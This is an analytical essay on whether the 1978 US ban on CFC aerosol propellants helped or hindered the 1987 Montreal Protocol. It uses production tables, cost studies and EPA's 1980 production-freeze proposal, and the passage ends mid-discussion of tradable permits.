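# Did the 1978 US Aerosol Ban Help or Hinder a Global CFC Agreement?

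## The 1978 ban and the two accounts of its effect

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable industrial chemicals that release ozone-destroying chlorine in the upper atmosphere. In March 1978 the United States banned most uses of them as propellants in spray cans. This was an act of unilateral restraint, meaning that the US limited its own use before others had agreed to do the same. Governments did not agree on international limits until the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. People disagree about whether the ban helped or hindered that treaty. Some think it made the problem look solved, which delayed wider action. Others think it gave the US standing to ask for a treaty, showed other countries that they could do without the propellants, and gave American producers a reason to want the same rules abroad.

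### CFCs and the ozone layer

Manufacturers first sold CFCs in the 1930s, as refrigerants. By the 1970s, CFCs were also used in spray cans, air conditioners, cleaning solvents and foams for insulation, cushions and packaging, according to Hammitt (2009), *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. They do not burn, are not toxic and react with almost nothing, which makes them suitable for products such as hairspray and deodorant. In 1974, aerosols accounted for about 62 percent of US use of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main propellants, and about 66 percent of use across the OECD's industrial countries, according to OECD figures reproduced in Bohm's *Controlling Refrigerant Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons*. Refrigerants were a distant second.

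In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that this inertness also made CFCs dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, ten to fifty kilometres above the ground, where intense ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, turning ozone into ordinary oxygen hundreds or thousands of times without being used up. Since ozone filters out ultraviolet light, less ozone means more skin cancer and probably damage to crops and marine life. All this was a prediction from chemistry and computer models. In 1978 the best estimates of the eventual ozone loss, if releases continued at the 1975 rate, ranged from roughly 10 to 17 percent, and critics could fairly object that no measurement had yet shown the ozone layer thinning.

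CFCs last so long that winds mix them around the globe, so a pound released in Europe does the same harm to the ozone above Ohio as a pound released in Ohio. *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* (Rabin, 1981) gives the figures that worried the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The US then produced about a third of world emissions. If it cut them at once by 70 percent and no other country acted, the eventual loss of ozone would be 26 percent instead of 32. Most of the danger to Americans came from emissions the US did not control, and foreign production was growing by about 9 percent a year. Either this growth or leakage, which is a rise abroad caused by one country's restriction, would outweigh a national cut.

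### The terms of the ban

The National Academy of Sciences broadly upheld the hypothesis in September 1976, and three federal agencies soon announced that they would act. In May 1977 they proposed a joint timetable, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) set out in a press notice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was responsible for deodorants, hair sprays, colognes and medicines, which made up about 85 percent of the products with CFC propellants. EPA was responsible for pesticides and industrial sprays, and CPSC for household cleaners and air fresheners. CPSC left EPA to write the rules for those products because EPA had broader powers under the new Toxic Substances Control Act. The final rules came out on 17 March 1978.

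The ban took effect in three steps, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). From 15 October 1978, chemical companies could no longer make CFCs for most aerosols. From 15 December, nobody could manufacture those aerosols with CFC propellants. From 15 April 1979, nobody could ship the banned products across state lines, although shops could sell their existing stock.

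The agencies treated any propellant use as "nonessential" unless they had put it on a list of exceptions. The list included asthma inhalers, contraceptive foams, some insecticides, sprays for aircraft maintenance and electrical cleaning, and a warning device for mines. FDA had proposed exempting sprays that fix cell samples for cancer tests, but its final rule, a copy of which is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)* (2024), removed them from the list and added an inhaled form of ergotamine, a migraine drug.

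The ban left many uses of CFCs legal. According to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), companies could still put CFCs in a spray can as a solvent or active ingredient, as long as the CFC was not the propellant. The ban also did not cover non-aerosol uses, which included refrigeration, air conditioning, foams and solvents. In 1977 CPSC promised that FDA and EPA would propose rules for those uses the following year, but by October 1978 EPA expected to decide "sometime next year" whether it needed any.

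Within its scope, the ban worked as intended. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) credits it with cutting aerosol use of CFCs by about 95 percent and total US consumption of CFCs by nearly half, though consumers had begun to turn away from aerosol sprays well before any rule took effect.

### From the ban to Montreal

Canada, Sweden, Norway and Denmark took similar steps. In 1980 the European Community (EC) settled for a much milder one, a 30 percent cut in aerosol use from 1976 levels. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) began drafting a convention in 1981.

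Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. It obliged its members to cooperate in research, exchange information, and adopt policies against activities likely to harm the ozone layer, but it set no limit on any chemical. CFCs appear only in an annex, among many substances that might affect ozone (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). When President Reagan sent the convention to the Senate that September, he said that governments "might in the future" consider common regulation necessary.

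In May 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had dropped sharply every spring since at least 1981. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs were the cause, but the "ozone hole" made ozone loss easier for the public to picture. Talks on a protocol resumed in December 1986, and on 16 September 1987 some two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty required its industrial members to freeze their production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and halve them by 1998. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not comply merely by importing CFCs instead of making them. The treaty also froze halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, and allowed developing countries a ten-year delay.

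### The case that the ban hindered a treaty

The argument that the ban got in the way is a chain, and a break anywhere in it weakens the conclusion:

- The ban removed the most visible use of CFCs, the one people held in their hands.
- Voters, reporters and officials concluded that the government had dealt with the ozone problem.
- Without their pressure nobody moved against the non-aerosol uses, which grew.
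- Governments and producers abroad also concluded, or found it convenient to conclude, that the Americans had taken care of it.
- Treaty talks therefore began later, or aimed lower, than they would have otherwise.

The complacency effect is the loss of pressure in the middle of this chain. Rabin, a Stanford law professor who had just spent a year at EPA, described both parts of it in 1981. He wrote that the aerosol ban had "appeared to have met public safety concerns" and warned that a deep American cut could backfire by "lulling foreign producers" into ignoring the problem for a while.

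Yet his views only partly support this side. He feared that a further cut EPA was considering in 1980 would cause complacency, but he did not say that the aerosol ban had done so. He thought the ban had moved the Europeans a little. He also remarked that anyone who studies regulators might have expected EPA to neglect the issue after 1978, but that it had kept paying for research and by mid-1980 was seriously considering stricter controls. Whatever the public felt, the agency had not become complacent in the first two years after the ban.

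Later events fit the chain better. EPA's own chronology of its CFC rules has no entry between March 1978 and September 1987. The Clinton White House's *Environmental Quality* describes the American ban and those of several other countries as a temporary check on demand, after which new applications drove world production up again. But the chronology does not explain the gap. The Reagan administration, in office from 1981, was unenthusiastic about new regulation of any kind, and Rabin noted that the newest laboratory data might lower the estimate of ozone loss from 16.5 percent to about 10 percent. Either could have stalled the non-aerosol rules even if the United States had never banned CFC aerosols.

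### The case that the ban helped

Here there are three separate mechanisms, and writers who credit American leadership often run them together.

In the demonstration effect, American firms switch to other gases or to pumps, and foreign governments see that the cost is small and impose the same cut. Bohm forecast this, writing that other countries "may well follow suit" because the ban appeared to do only modest harm to consumption and employment. But it is doubtful that governments would follow just because they had seen the American result. Andersen and colleagues report that the European aerosol industry went on denying that alternatives existed, even though the European sprays sold in the United States had been free of CFCs since the ban. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that powerful governments in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union still opposed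 controls on the grounds that alternatives did not exist, cost too much or would not work. They had some excuse, because a treaty on CFCs had to cover refrigerators, and changing the propellant in a deodorant does not prove that a refrigerator can run without CFC-12.

A government that has already accepted a burden at home gains a reputation that makes it more credible abroad. It is harder to accuse of using the environment as a pretext, and its partners have more reason to believe that it will keep a bargain. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) counts American leadership, including early action on aerosols, among the factors critical to the success at Montreal. Singer (2023), in *Chlorofluorocarbons Are Banned in the United States*, makes the stronger claim that the ban made other nations more willing to discuss the ozone problem productively. He offers little evidence to separate the ban's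 effect from that of the international meetings held in the same years, and one of his figures is badly wrong. He says that 97 percent of aerosols contained CFCs, but CPSC found them in between a third and a half of American cans. Rabin gives more specific evidence, listing the EC's partial cut in aerosols, its freeze on production capacity and its promise of further talks as responses to the American ban.

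The competitive motive is financial. American firms restricted at home want their foreign rivals restricted too, so they stop opposing a treaty and start pressing for one. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019) says that after 1978 the EC, the world's largest producer and exporter, could keep using cheap CFCs while Americans paid for more expensive substitutes.

That premise looks wrong for spray cans. CPSC reported in 1977 that products without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less, so an American deodorant maker had little to fear from a rival who kept the old propellant. The companies that sold CFCs did lose a market. DuPont was the largest of them, and Maxwell (1997) describes how its new chairman, Irving Shapiro, faced calls for an aerosol ban in his first year. But according to Hammitt, American industry came to support international controls partly because it feared that *new* domestic rules,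 without matching rules abroad, would weaken its position. If he is right, the aerosol ban mattered mainly because it showed that Washington was prepared to regulate alone, and the burden of the ban itself mattered little.

These mechanisms are compatible with one another and with complacency. The same ban could have made the public complacent, failed to impress the Europeans and frightened DuPont.

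### What "helped" means, and compared with what

A ban could help a treaty by bringing it about earlier, making it stricter, or bringing more countries into it. These goals can conflict. Governments might have signed a treaty in 1983 if it had required only a cut in aerosol use, but that treaty could have made the 1987 Montreal Protocol harder to get. Strictness also depends on the baseline. Hammitt observes that Montreal required equal percentage cuts from 1986 levels, when the US had already given up most of its aerosol use and the Europeans had not. The same 50 percent cut was therefore harder for the US, because the Europeans could meet part of their obligation with the cheap cuts that Americans had made years before.

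Whether the ban helped or hindered the treaty, it benefited the ozone layer by cutting American CFC emissions.

Then there is the counterfactual, the thing that would have happened instead. At least three are worth keeping apart.

Even without a federal ban, the use of CFCs in spray cans would have fallen from its 1974 level, since consumers were already buying fewer of them, Oregon had passed its own ban, and firms such as SC Johnson were advertising against CFCs. The federal rules would therefore deserve credit or blame only for what they added to that decline. Without the ban, spray cans would also have remained the public's most familiar target, which might have sustained the campaign against CFCs, or people might have lost interest.

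The US could also have made a wider unilateral cut in 1978 that included foams, solvents and refrigeration. This was plausible, since the agencies held public meetings on the non-aerosol uses in October 1977 and February 1978. A wider cut would have prevented much of the later regrowth and given far more American firms a grievance against foreign competitors. It would also have been open to Rabin's worry about lulling, because the more the US cut by itself, the less urgent the remaining cuts could seem.

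Lastly, the US could have waited to act jointly with other countries. Some comments to FDA urged this because most nations had not begun to regulate. The commissioner replied that concern was already international, citing a UNEP scientific meeting in March 1977 and a meeting of policy officials that April. But Resources for the Future's *Aerosol Sprays*, written while the American agencies were taking their first steps, found most European countries and Japan more cautious, so a joint measure would presumably have moved at their pace.

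The judgment of the ban depends largely on which of these alternatives it is compared with. The charge of complacency is strongest if the ban took the place of a wider cut, or of a public campaign that would have kept its target and eventually won one. The claim about credibility is strongest if the alternative was waiting. It is consistent to believe that the ban brought a treaty closer than waiting would have, but left it further off than a bolder law would have.

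The order of events is not in dispute, but it doesn't show whether the ban helped or delayed the treaty. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* divides the history into a domestic stage in the 1970s and an international one in the 1980s, a sequence equally consistent with both accounts. There was only one such ban and one such treaty, and too much else happened between them to isolate the ban's effect. Peter Morrisette, in Resources for the Future's *Negotiating Agreements on Global Change*, attributes the agreement to three developments between 1985 and 1987: firmer science, public alarm over the ozone hole, and the prospect of affordable substitutes. He doesn't list the aerosol ban, though he does say that the treaty rested on seventeen years of earlier decisions.

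Each step in the argument therefore needs its own kind of evidence. Production figures can show whether non-aerosol uses grew after 1978, but it takes newspapers and official papers to show whether they grew because people had relaxed. Those sources reveal little about what a chemical company wanted. Its own records are better for that, if one allows for what it had reason to leave out. The negotiating record can show whether delegates brought up the American ban and whether anyone gave way when they did. Comparing countries is less helpful, because those most worried about ozone were likely both to ban sprays and to push for a treaty, and the worry could explain both. An economic model can show that going first may discourage others or draw them in, depending on the assumptions, but archival evidence is needed to tell whether the Europeans of 1987 fitted those assumptions.

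## What production and cost figures show about cuts and substitutes

World production of the two main CFCs fell by about a quarter between 1974 and 1982, then climbed back almost to its old peak by 1987. The fall had started well before the ban, and the later growth came mostly from uses the ban did not cover. In 1980, while production was still falling, someone could reasonably have thought that the problem was shrinking.

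### Production from 1973 to 1987

The basic series is AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, which an industry research programme compiled from manufacturers' figures and which gives yearly output of each chemical. Two tables held by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002), divide the output by use from 1976. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985) give European Community (EC) production from 1976 to 1981, including a small quantity of imports. The table below adds CFC-11 and CFC-12 together, in thousands of metric tons.

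| Year | World, all uses | Spray cans | Other uses | EC production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 772 | – | – | – |
| 1974 | 813 | – | – | – |
| 1975 | 695 | – | – | – |
| 1976 | 751 | 432 | 318 | 326 |
| 1977 | 703 | 351 | 352 | 319 |
| 1978 | 681 | 307 | 374 | 307 |
| 1979 | 647 | 255 | 392 | 304 |
| 1980 | 640 | 243 | 397 | 296 |
| 1981 | 638 | 222 | 417 | 300 |
| 1982 | 599 | 208 | 391 | – |
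| 1983 | 647 | 212 | 435 | – |
| 1984 | 694 | 219 | 476 | – |
| 1985 | 703 | 220 | 483 | – |
| 1986 | 749 | 224 | 524 | – |
| 1987 | 807 | 225 | 582 | – |

These totals are somewhat too low. UNEP circulated the same CFC-11 figures, in pounds, in the early 1980s as the output of "reporting companies", which did not include producers in Communist countries. *Social and Economic Implications of Controlling the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons* (Kendall, Bevington and Crayston 1978), a study by the consulting firm Metra for the European Commission, put the reporting companies' sales at 92.5 percent of estimated world output in 1977. The American company Union Carbide reported only through 1977, but it had apparently stopped making CFCs, since it is missing from EPA's October 1978 list of American producers. Its absence from the later figures therefore probably does not exaggerate the decline.

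The breakdown by use also calls for some caution. Total sales equal total production to the ton in every year shown, as if companies' stocks never changed. The manufacturers presumably estimated each use's share and applied it to total production.

AFEAS does not break its totals down by country, which leaves only a few firm figures for the United States. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) charts American production against an estimate for the rest of the world, calculated by subtracting US trade commission figures from the industry's world total. The paper does not print yearly values, and its method counts any discrepancy between the two sources as foreign output.

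In 1974, according to Kendall and colleagues, the US accounted for 51.5 percent of the use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the OECD countries, and the EC for 31.8 percent. They put the EC's use at about 223,000 tons, which implies that the US used around 360,000 tons. The rest of that year's world production was around 450,000 tons. Rabin states that by about 1980 the US produced a third of world emissions. If its share of production was the same, US production had fallen to roughly 210,000 tons, and the rest of the world produced about 430,000 tons. These crude estimates suggest that most of the decline in world production up to 1980 occurred in the US. None of these sources shows how the regrowth after 1982 was divided between the US and other countries.

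The EC column shows that European output fell by 8 percent between 1976 and 1981. This is partial evidence against leakage, since output should have risen if the American cut had simply moved production to Europe. Europe's share of the reported total rose from 43 to 47 percent, but only because output elsewhere fell faster.

### The decline before the ban

When the ban began in October 1978, EPA announced that CFC releases from aerosols had already fallen from 511 million pounds (232,000 metric tons) in 1973 to about 300 million pounds (136,000 metric tons) in 1977. This 41 percent drop came before the government had issued a final rule. The 1973 figure is believable because aerosols accounted for 62 percent of American CFC use in 1974, and 62 percent of 360,000 tons is 223,000 tons.

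The ban then removed nearly all the rest. EPA's later claim of a 95 percent cut implies that 15 to 25 million pounds remained, depending on whether the agency measured from 1977 or from 1973. So roughly 210 million pounds of the decline came before 1978 and roughly 280 million came after.

Even the 280 million is probably too much to credit to the ban, because use was already falling by about 12 percent a year between 1973 and 1977. At that pace it would have reached 230 million pounds in 1979 and about 100 million in 1985 without a federal rule. By this estimate, the ban reduced use by around 200 million pounds in its first full year, and by less each year after that.

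There are reasons to doubt that the old pace would have lasted. The US economy was in recession in 1974 and 1975, which must account for part of the early fall, and world production of the two CFCs rose again by 8 percent in 1976. The largest yearly drop in the spray-can column came between 1976 and 1977, by which time three federal agencies had announced that they would act. Manufacturers who expected a ban had good reason to change their formulas early, and regulators deserve credit for a decline of that kind even though it came before the regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe, however, think the market moved faster than the politicians. They date the shift to 1975, when SC Johnson gave up CFC propellants and other large consumer companies followed.

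European figures provide a limited test of how far publicity alone could reduce CFC use. Sales of CFCs for aerosols in the EC fell by 7.8 percent in 1977, with no Community rule in force, while the number of cans filled hardly changed (1,874 million in 1976 and 1,867 million in 1977). European companies were evidently using less CFC per can or had begun to switch propellants. The fall in America was somewhat steeper, averaging about 12 percent a year.

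Shoppers and manufacturers had already cut the use of CFC spray cans by two-fifths by 1977, before the ban. If the trend had continued, about a fifth of the original use would have been left by 1985, the year of the Vienna Convention. This weakens the charge that the ban caused complacency by taking away the campaigners' best target, since most of that use would have ended without a ban.

### How the other uses made up the loss

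Growth in other uses can cancel a one-time cut. Suppose that sprays account for half of all CFC use and end at once, while everything else grows by 7 percent a year. If total use starts at 100, it drops to 50 and then reaches 50 × 1.07ⁿ after *n* years. It returns to 100 when 1.07ⁿ = 2, which takes ln 2 / ln 1.07, or about 10.2 years.

The recovery time depends heavily on sprays' starting share of use and on how fast other uses grow. It is about 14 years if sprays start at 62 percent of use, as they did in the US, or if they start at half but other uses grow at 5 percent a year.

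World production took ten years to return to its 1976 level, as in the example, but the match is partly luck. Spray-can use fell by only 48 percent between 1976 and 1987, instead of disappearing, because most other countries kept using CFC propellants. Other uses grew by an average of 5.6 percent a year, with a dip in 1982, rather than the example's 7 percent. The smaller drop and slower growth roughly cancelled out.

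The length of the recovery also depends on the starting year. Thirteen years after the 1974 peak, the recovery was still just short of complete, but it took only eight years measured from 1977, the last full year before the ban. Maxwell and Briscoe write that by the mid-1980s growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had "more than offset" the losses from the American ban, which is true only on the 1977 baseline.

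Almost all the growth came from two uses. Closed-cell foam, the rigid kind that insulates buildings and refrigerators, used 59,000 tons of the two CFCs in 1976 and 220,000 in 1987. Use in refrigeration and air conditioning rose from 155,000 tons to 247,000 over the same period. The table omits CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, whose output rose from 104,000 tons in 1980 to 226,000 in 1987. Kendall and colleagues had warned in 1978 that growth in other chemicals and uses could cancel out the effect of restricting particular ones.

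The ban itself may have contributed slightly to this growth. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the loss of the American aerosol market left producers with excess capacity, and that prices were flat in real terms for more than a decade. Cheap CFCs would have encouraged companies to use more of them. The effect on refrigerators must have been slight, since the refrigerant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost, but makers of foam packaging were more sensitive to price. The larger causes of growth were unrelated to spray cans. Kendall and colleagues expected rigid foam to grow by about 8 percent a year in Europe, and faster if energy conservation became more important.

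If the other uses would have grown anyway, it is misleading to say that they undid the ban. If spray-can use had stayed at its 1976 level while everything else grew as it did, production in 1987 would have been about a quarter higher. The reductions in spray-can use from 1977 to 1987, only part of which the ban caused, add up to about 2.1 million tons, or nearly three years of world production at the 1976 rate.

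Production figures also overstate how quickly emissions recovered. A spray can releases its propellant within months, while a refrigerator or a sheet of insulation holds most of its CFC for years. UNFCCC's *CFC-11 Production and release data* and *CFC-12 Production and release data* show that in 1975 production of the two chemicals fell by 14 percent but releases fell by only 3 percent, and that more CFC-12 escaped that year than the companies made. In the 1980s, as production shifted from hairspray to insulation, a growing share of the CFCs stayed in products that would leak them later, so emissions in 1987 were further below their old peak than production was below its own.

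### What went into the cans, and what it cost

Manufacturers switched most American sprays to hydrocarbons, mainly propane and butane, and replaced others with mechanical pumps, which need no propellant gas. Carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide suited some products, but Kendall and colleagues thought hydrocarbons were the only realistic choice for most, especially hairsprays and deodorants.

Hydrocarbons are flammable. They are also poorer solvents than CFCs, so a manufacturer could not swap one for the other without changing the product. In Europe, a can with more than 45 percent flammable contents had to carry a warning label, which put off buyers. Some fillers could not handle flammable gas safely in their existing plants and would have had to move or close. Engineers had begun to find ways around these problems. New valves could spray a mixture of hydrocarbon and water, even for products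 where water had once seemed unacceptable, and the industry was testing dimethyl ether, which is a better solvent than hydrocarbons and less flammable.

Hydrocarbon sprays, however, were cheaper. In May 1977 CPSC published EPA's forecast that consumers would save $58 million to $240 million a year. Multiplying the CFC share of the 2.4 billion cans sold each year (a third to a half) by the price gap of 8 to 19 cents gives a similar range, $64 million to $228 million, so the forecast seems to be little more than this calculation. EPA took for granted that people would like the new sprays as much as the old. Consumers apparently did not mind them. By October 1978 EPA was telling consumers that they might not notice any difference, because so many brands had already changed.

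EPA also forecast that the aerosol industry would lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years. Nobody seems to have tallied the actual losses, but there is reason to think the forecast exaggerated what the ban itself would cost the companies that filled and sold sprays. Andersen and colleagues say that almost every American company had moved away from CFCs before the ban, and that in Mexico the aerosol industry led the switch, with government support, because the alternatives were so much cheaper. Companies don't usually make such a change voluntarily if it loses them money. The switch more clearly hurt the companies that made CFCs.

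Kendall and colleagues finished their European study in October 1978, the month the American phaseout began. They compared three policies: a ban on nonessential CFC sprays after three years, the same ban after five, and a 50 percent cut within three years, followed by a full ban two years later if the science still justified it.

The forecast costs to the aerosol industry were modest. The three-year ban would reduce the value the industry added to the economy by at most 210 million European units of account a year, or about 10 percent, and either of the five-year policies would reduce it by half as much. At the study's exchange rate, these reductions equal about $260 million and $130 million. That is close to EPA's range for the US, although the two forecasts measure different things. Probably no more than 3,000 of the industry's 43,000 workers would lose their jobs, but more than twice that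 number might face disruption as large fillers took business from small ones.

A ban would have hurt the CFC producers more. Sprays accounted for 70 percent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 sold in the EC, compared with 38 percent elsewhere. A ban in 1982 would have cut producers' sales of the two chemicals to about 42 percent of their 1977 volume and left their plants running at less than 40 percent of capacity, too little to be viable, so some would have had to close. Direct job losses would have been small, since at least 1,500 of the 2,300 workers would probably have stayed, but up to 2,000 more jobs were at risk in mines that produced fluorspar, a raw material for CFCs. The mines were mostly in rural areas with little other work and had already lost much of their export trade because of American regulation.

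The European study contained arguments for both sides. Cheap butane made a ban affordable for consumers and spray companies, but it didn't help chemical producers whose business was selling CFCs. A government could therefore have judged a ban affordable or ruinous, depending on which of these groups it listened to.

### Sprays were the easiest use

The European study gives the demonstration effect some support. Kendall and colleagues cited the American conversion as evidence that European companies could adapt "for the great majority of products", given enough time. They thought three years would be rather short and five would be adequate. American companies had only nineteen months between the proposed timetable and the last day they could fill a can with CFCs.

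Most of the conversion away from CFC aerosols happened before the ban took effect, so much of the evidence that manufacturers could switch came from the market rather than the ban. That evidence also had limited influence, since the European Commission already had the study when the EC settled for a 30 percent cut in 1980.

Subtracting American releases from the world total puts spray-can use outside the United States at about 215,000 tons in 1977 and, if the US was down to 5 percent of its 1973 level, about 213,000 tons in 1987. The estimate is rough because it subtracts releases from sales, and it hides differences between countries. Sweden had a ban and the EC had its 30 percent cut, so other countries must have used more. Even so, the total barely changed in ten years, which suggests that the American example did not have a powerful effect abroad.

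World use of the two CFCs in sprays then fell from 225,000 tons in 1987 to 98,000 in 1989, before the Montreal Protocol required anything more than a freeze. Sprays accounted for all of the 125,000-ton fall in total production over those two years. Whether the treaty or renewed public alarm caused the drop, other countries could evidently have switched away from CFC sprays years earlier, as the Americans had urged.

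It was also of limited help with other uses of CFCs. The main evidence on these, summarised by Rabin, is a study that the Rand Corporation, a research institute, completed for EPA in June 1980. Rand expected American production to grow by 7 percent a year and emissions to more than double by 1990, with foams and solvents growing fastest. It found that companies could use existing technology to recover and recycle CFCs in parts of the foam industry, improve solvent equipment, and substitute other chemicals in certain kinds of refrigeration. It found no such controls for car air conditioners or building insulation, two of the most important uses. If the government had required every feasible control, CFC use would still have grown, but more slowly.

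The European study came to similar conclusions. Manufacturers had given up the earlier refrigerants, ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, for most purposes because they were toxic, flammable or inefficient. New equipment could often run on CFC-22, which harms ozone much less, but existing equipment was hard to convert and lasted for many years. No substitute gave rigid foam comparable insulation, and a ban would have more or less ended the rigid foam industry. Some electronics manufacturers had no good replacement for CFC-113.

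Some CFC emissions could be cut without a substitute. Kendall and colleagues estimated that about 70 percent of refrigerant sales went to replace gas that had leaked or become contaminated. Much of that was preventable with tighter equipment and more careful servicing. In a later Rand study, *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions*, Mooz, Dole and colleagues (1982) reviewed about 100 ways to reduce non-aerosol emissions and judged that nine could go ahead without serious economic harm nationwide. Nine is a small number, but more than industry's talk of having no alternatives would suggest.

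A limit on total production would also have been inexpensive for the economy as a whole. In another Rand study, *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, Palmer and Quinn (1981) estimated that holding American output at its 1980 level would cost between $275 million and $342 million in total over the decade. EPA had expected the aerosol industry to lose nearly that much in a single bad year. But the cap would make CFCs scarcer and more expensive, and the higher prices would move up to twelve times the cap's cost, some $4 billion, from CFC users and their customers to other parts of the economy. Some makers of foam packaging might close, with up to 2,000 layoffs. By this estimate, the difficulty in restricting the other uses was mainly political, because many companies would have to pay much more and, unlike the spray companies, had no cheaper gas to switch to.

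Foreign competition also mattered more for foam products than it had for sprays. Kendall and colleagues warned that without CFC-blown foam, European refrigerators would need thicker, heavier walls and could not compete in export markets where the old foam was still legal. They also warned that controlling furniture foam in only some countries would create "major inequalities in competitiveness". A refrigerator maker that gave up CFCs before its rivals therefore had a good reason to want a treaty, unlike a deodorant maker.

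The chemicals that eventually replaced CFCs in refrigerators came from a separate line of research, which DuPont and others had pursued and then dropped. One of these chemicals, HFC-134a, replaced CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners. AFEAS records no production of it until 1990, and only 189 tons that year.

### Falling production and the sense of urgency

In *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, a talk given soon after the Montreal Protocol, Daniel Albritton, an atmospheric scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, directly linked CFC production to public concern. He said that for a while it seemed the problem "might take care of itself". He attributed the decline in production to the American ban, which he dated to 1974, four years too early. Because the ban came in 1978, the decline from 1974 to 1978 was mostly due to shoppers, companies and the recession.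 If falling production did make people less concerned, the ban was only one of the reasons it fell.

The fall in CFC production did not reassure EPA, which proposed a freeze on American production in October 1980, when the world total was a fifth below its peak. The fall may have reassured others, but the figures don't show who was following them or what they concluded. By 1982 scientific estimates of ozone loss were falling too, so an official who felt less concerned could have cited either trend.

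The growth of the other uses is no better as evidence of complacency, since refrigeration and foams would also have grown if the public had stayed alarmed but no substitutes were available. Non-aerosol use grew by about 5 percent a year from 1978 to 1987, without the burst of growth one might expect if the ban had made people careless. By comparison, total production grew by nearly 10 percent a year from 1970 to 1974, when few people had heard of the ozone problem.

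Albritton also said that renewed growth in production was one of the main reasons interest in regulation revived. Manufacturers' returns clearly showed that growth by 1984, a year before the British report that brought the ozone hole to the world's attention.

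## What official documents and press coverage show about lost urgency

The officials who wrote the aerosol ban did not think it had solved the ozone problem. In 1980 EPA announced that further controls on CFCs were needed and proposed limiting their production for all uses. But the United States adopted no new limit on CFCs before the Montreal Protocol. Public complacency caused by the ban may have contributed to this. However, in the same few years scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss and a president who disliked new regulation took office, and there is better evidence for both of those causes.

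### The freeze EPA proposed in 1980

EPA announced its plan abroad first, at a meeting of governments in Oslo in April 1980. In *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, its deputy administrator, Barbara Blum (1980), said that the United States would propose holding its CFC production at the 1979 level, about 551 million pounds (250,000 metric tons) a year. She called the aerosol controls that the United States and other countries had adopted "first steps" and said that no country could solve the problem alone, however severe its measures. Canada agreed to consider a similar limit, but the other governments agreed only to work toward comparable goals by whatever means they had.

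On 7 October EPA published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which US agencies use to seek comments before drafting a rule. Rabin described the notice in detail the following spring. EPA had kept working on CFCs after the aerosol ban, as he noted, partly because the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 required it to sponsor research, report its findings, and regulate unreasonable dangers to the ozone layer. Roger Pielke argues in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that the law's wording made regulation the default even while the science was uncertain.

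The research soon produced worse news. In late 1979 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC releases at the 1977 rate would eventually destroy 16.5 percent of the ozone layer, half of that within 35 years, with a margin of error from 5 to 28 percent. If releases grew by 7 percent a year, the Academy saw a 75 percent chance that the loss would exceed 30 percent. Even a 16.5 percent loss would mean several hundred thousand more cases of the less dangerous skin cancers in the United States, and several thousand more melanomas a year.

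EPA considered waiting for more evidence, stopping growth, or cutting production substantially. It rejected waiting. The United States could achieve little alone, but Rabin argued that if it did nothing, other countries might also do nothing. Foreign governments and the American CFC industry would take the delay as a sign that the US government was not really worried.

EPA also rejected substantial cuts for the time being because it calculated that an immediate 70 percent cut by the United States alone would lower the eventual ozone loss only from 32 percent to 26 percent. The calculation assumed that other countries would impose no controls and that world emissions would stop growing in 1990.

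The United States produced about a third of world emissions, so cutting its own by 70 percent could remove a little under a quarter of the total. If emissions abroad grew 9 percent a year, as EPA expected, other countries would replace that amount in about three and a half years. If every country had made the same cut, the eventual ozone loss would have fallen to about 10 percent, assuming that loss is roughly proportional to emissions.

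EPA's growth forecast was too high. World production of the two main CFCs rose by only about 3.4 percent a year from 1980 to 1987, according to the manufacturers' later figures, so the 32 percent figure was probably too pessimistic even under the chemistry of the time. The comparison between the two figures is more reliable, since it depends mostly on how much of the world's CFCs the Americans released.

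Rabin feared that a deep American cut would lull foreign producers, but he also warned against waiting. These two views depend on different guesses about how foreign governments would respond. A deep cut was a good idea if they tended to copy the United States, but it would have let them carry on as before if they tended to take advantage of American action.

Rabin himself said that the Europeans had responded to the aerosol ban, the nearest precedent, with limited controls of their own. He offered no evidence that they would become complacent.

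EPA planned to freeze CFC production at the current level and make large cuts later, when other producing countries took corresponding steps. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA to propose a curb on anti-ozone chemicals* described the freeze as a short-term strategy that would leave time to persuade those countries. The freeze also spared EPA from deciding how much ozone loss was acceptable.

### Why the freeze was harder than the aerosol ban

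EPA favoured carrying out the freeze with tradable permits, which economists had discussed at length but no regulator had tried. The agency would issue enough permits to cover current production, each good for a fixed amount of chlorine. Companies could buy and sell them, so those that could cheaply do without CFCs would sell to those that could not. The Rand Corporation estimated that permits would cost industry about half as much as rules specifying the equipment or substitute for each kind of factory.

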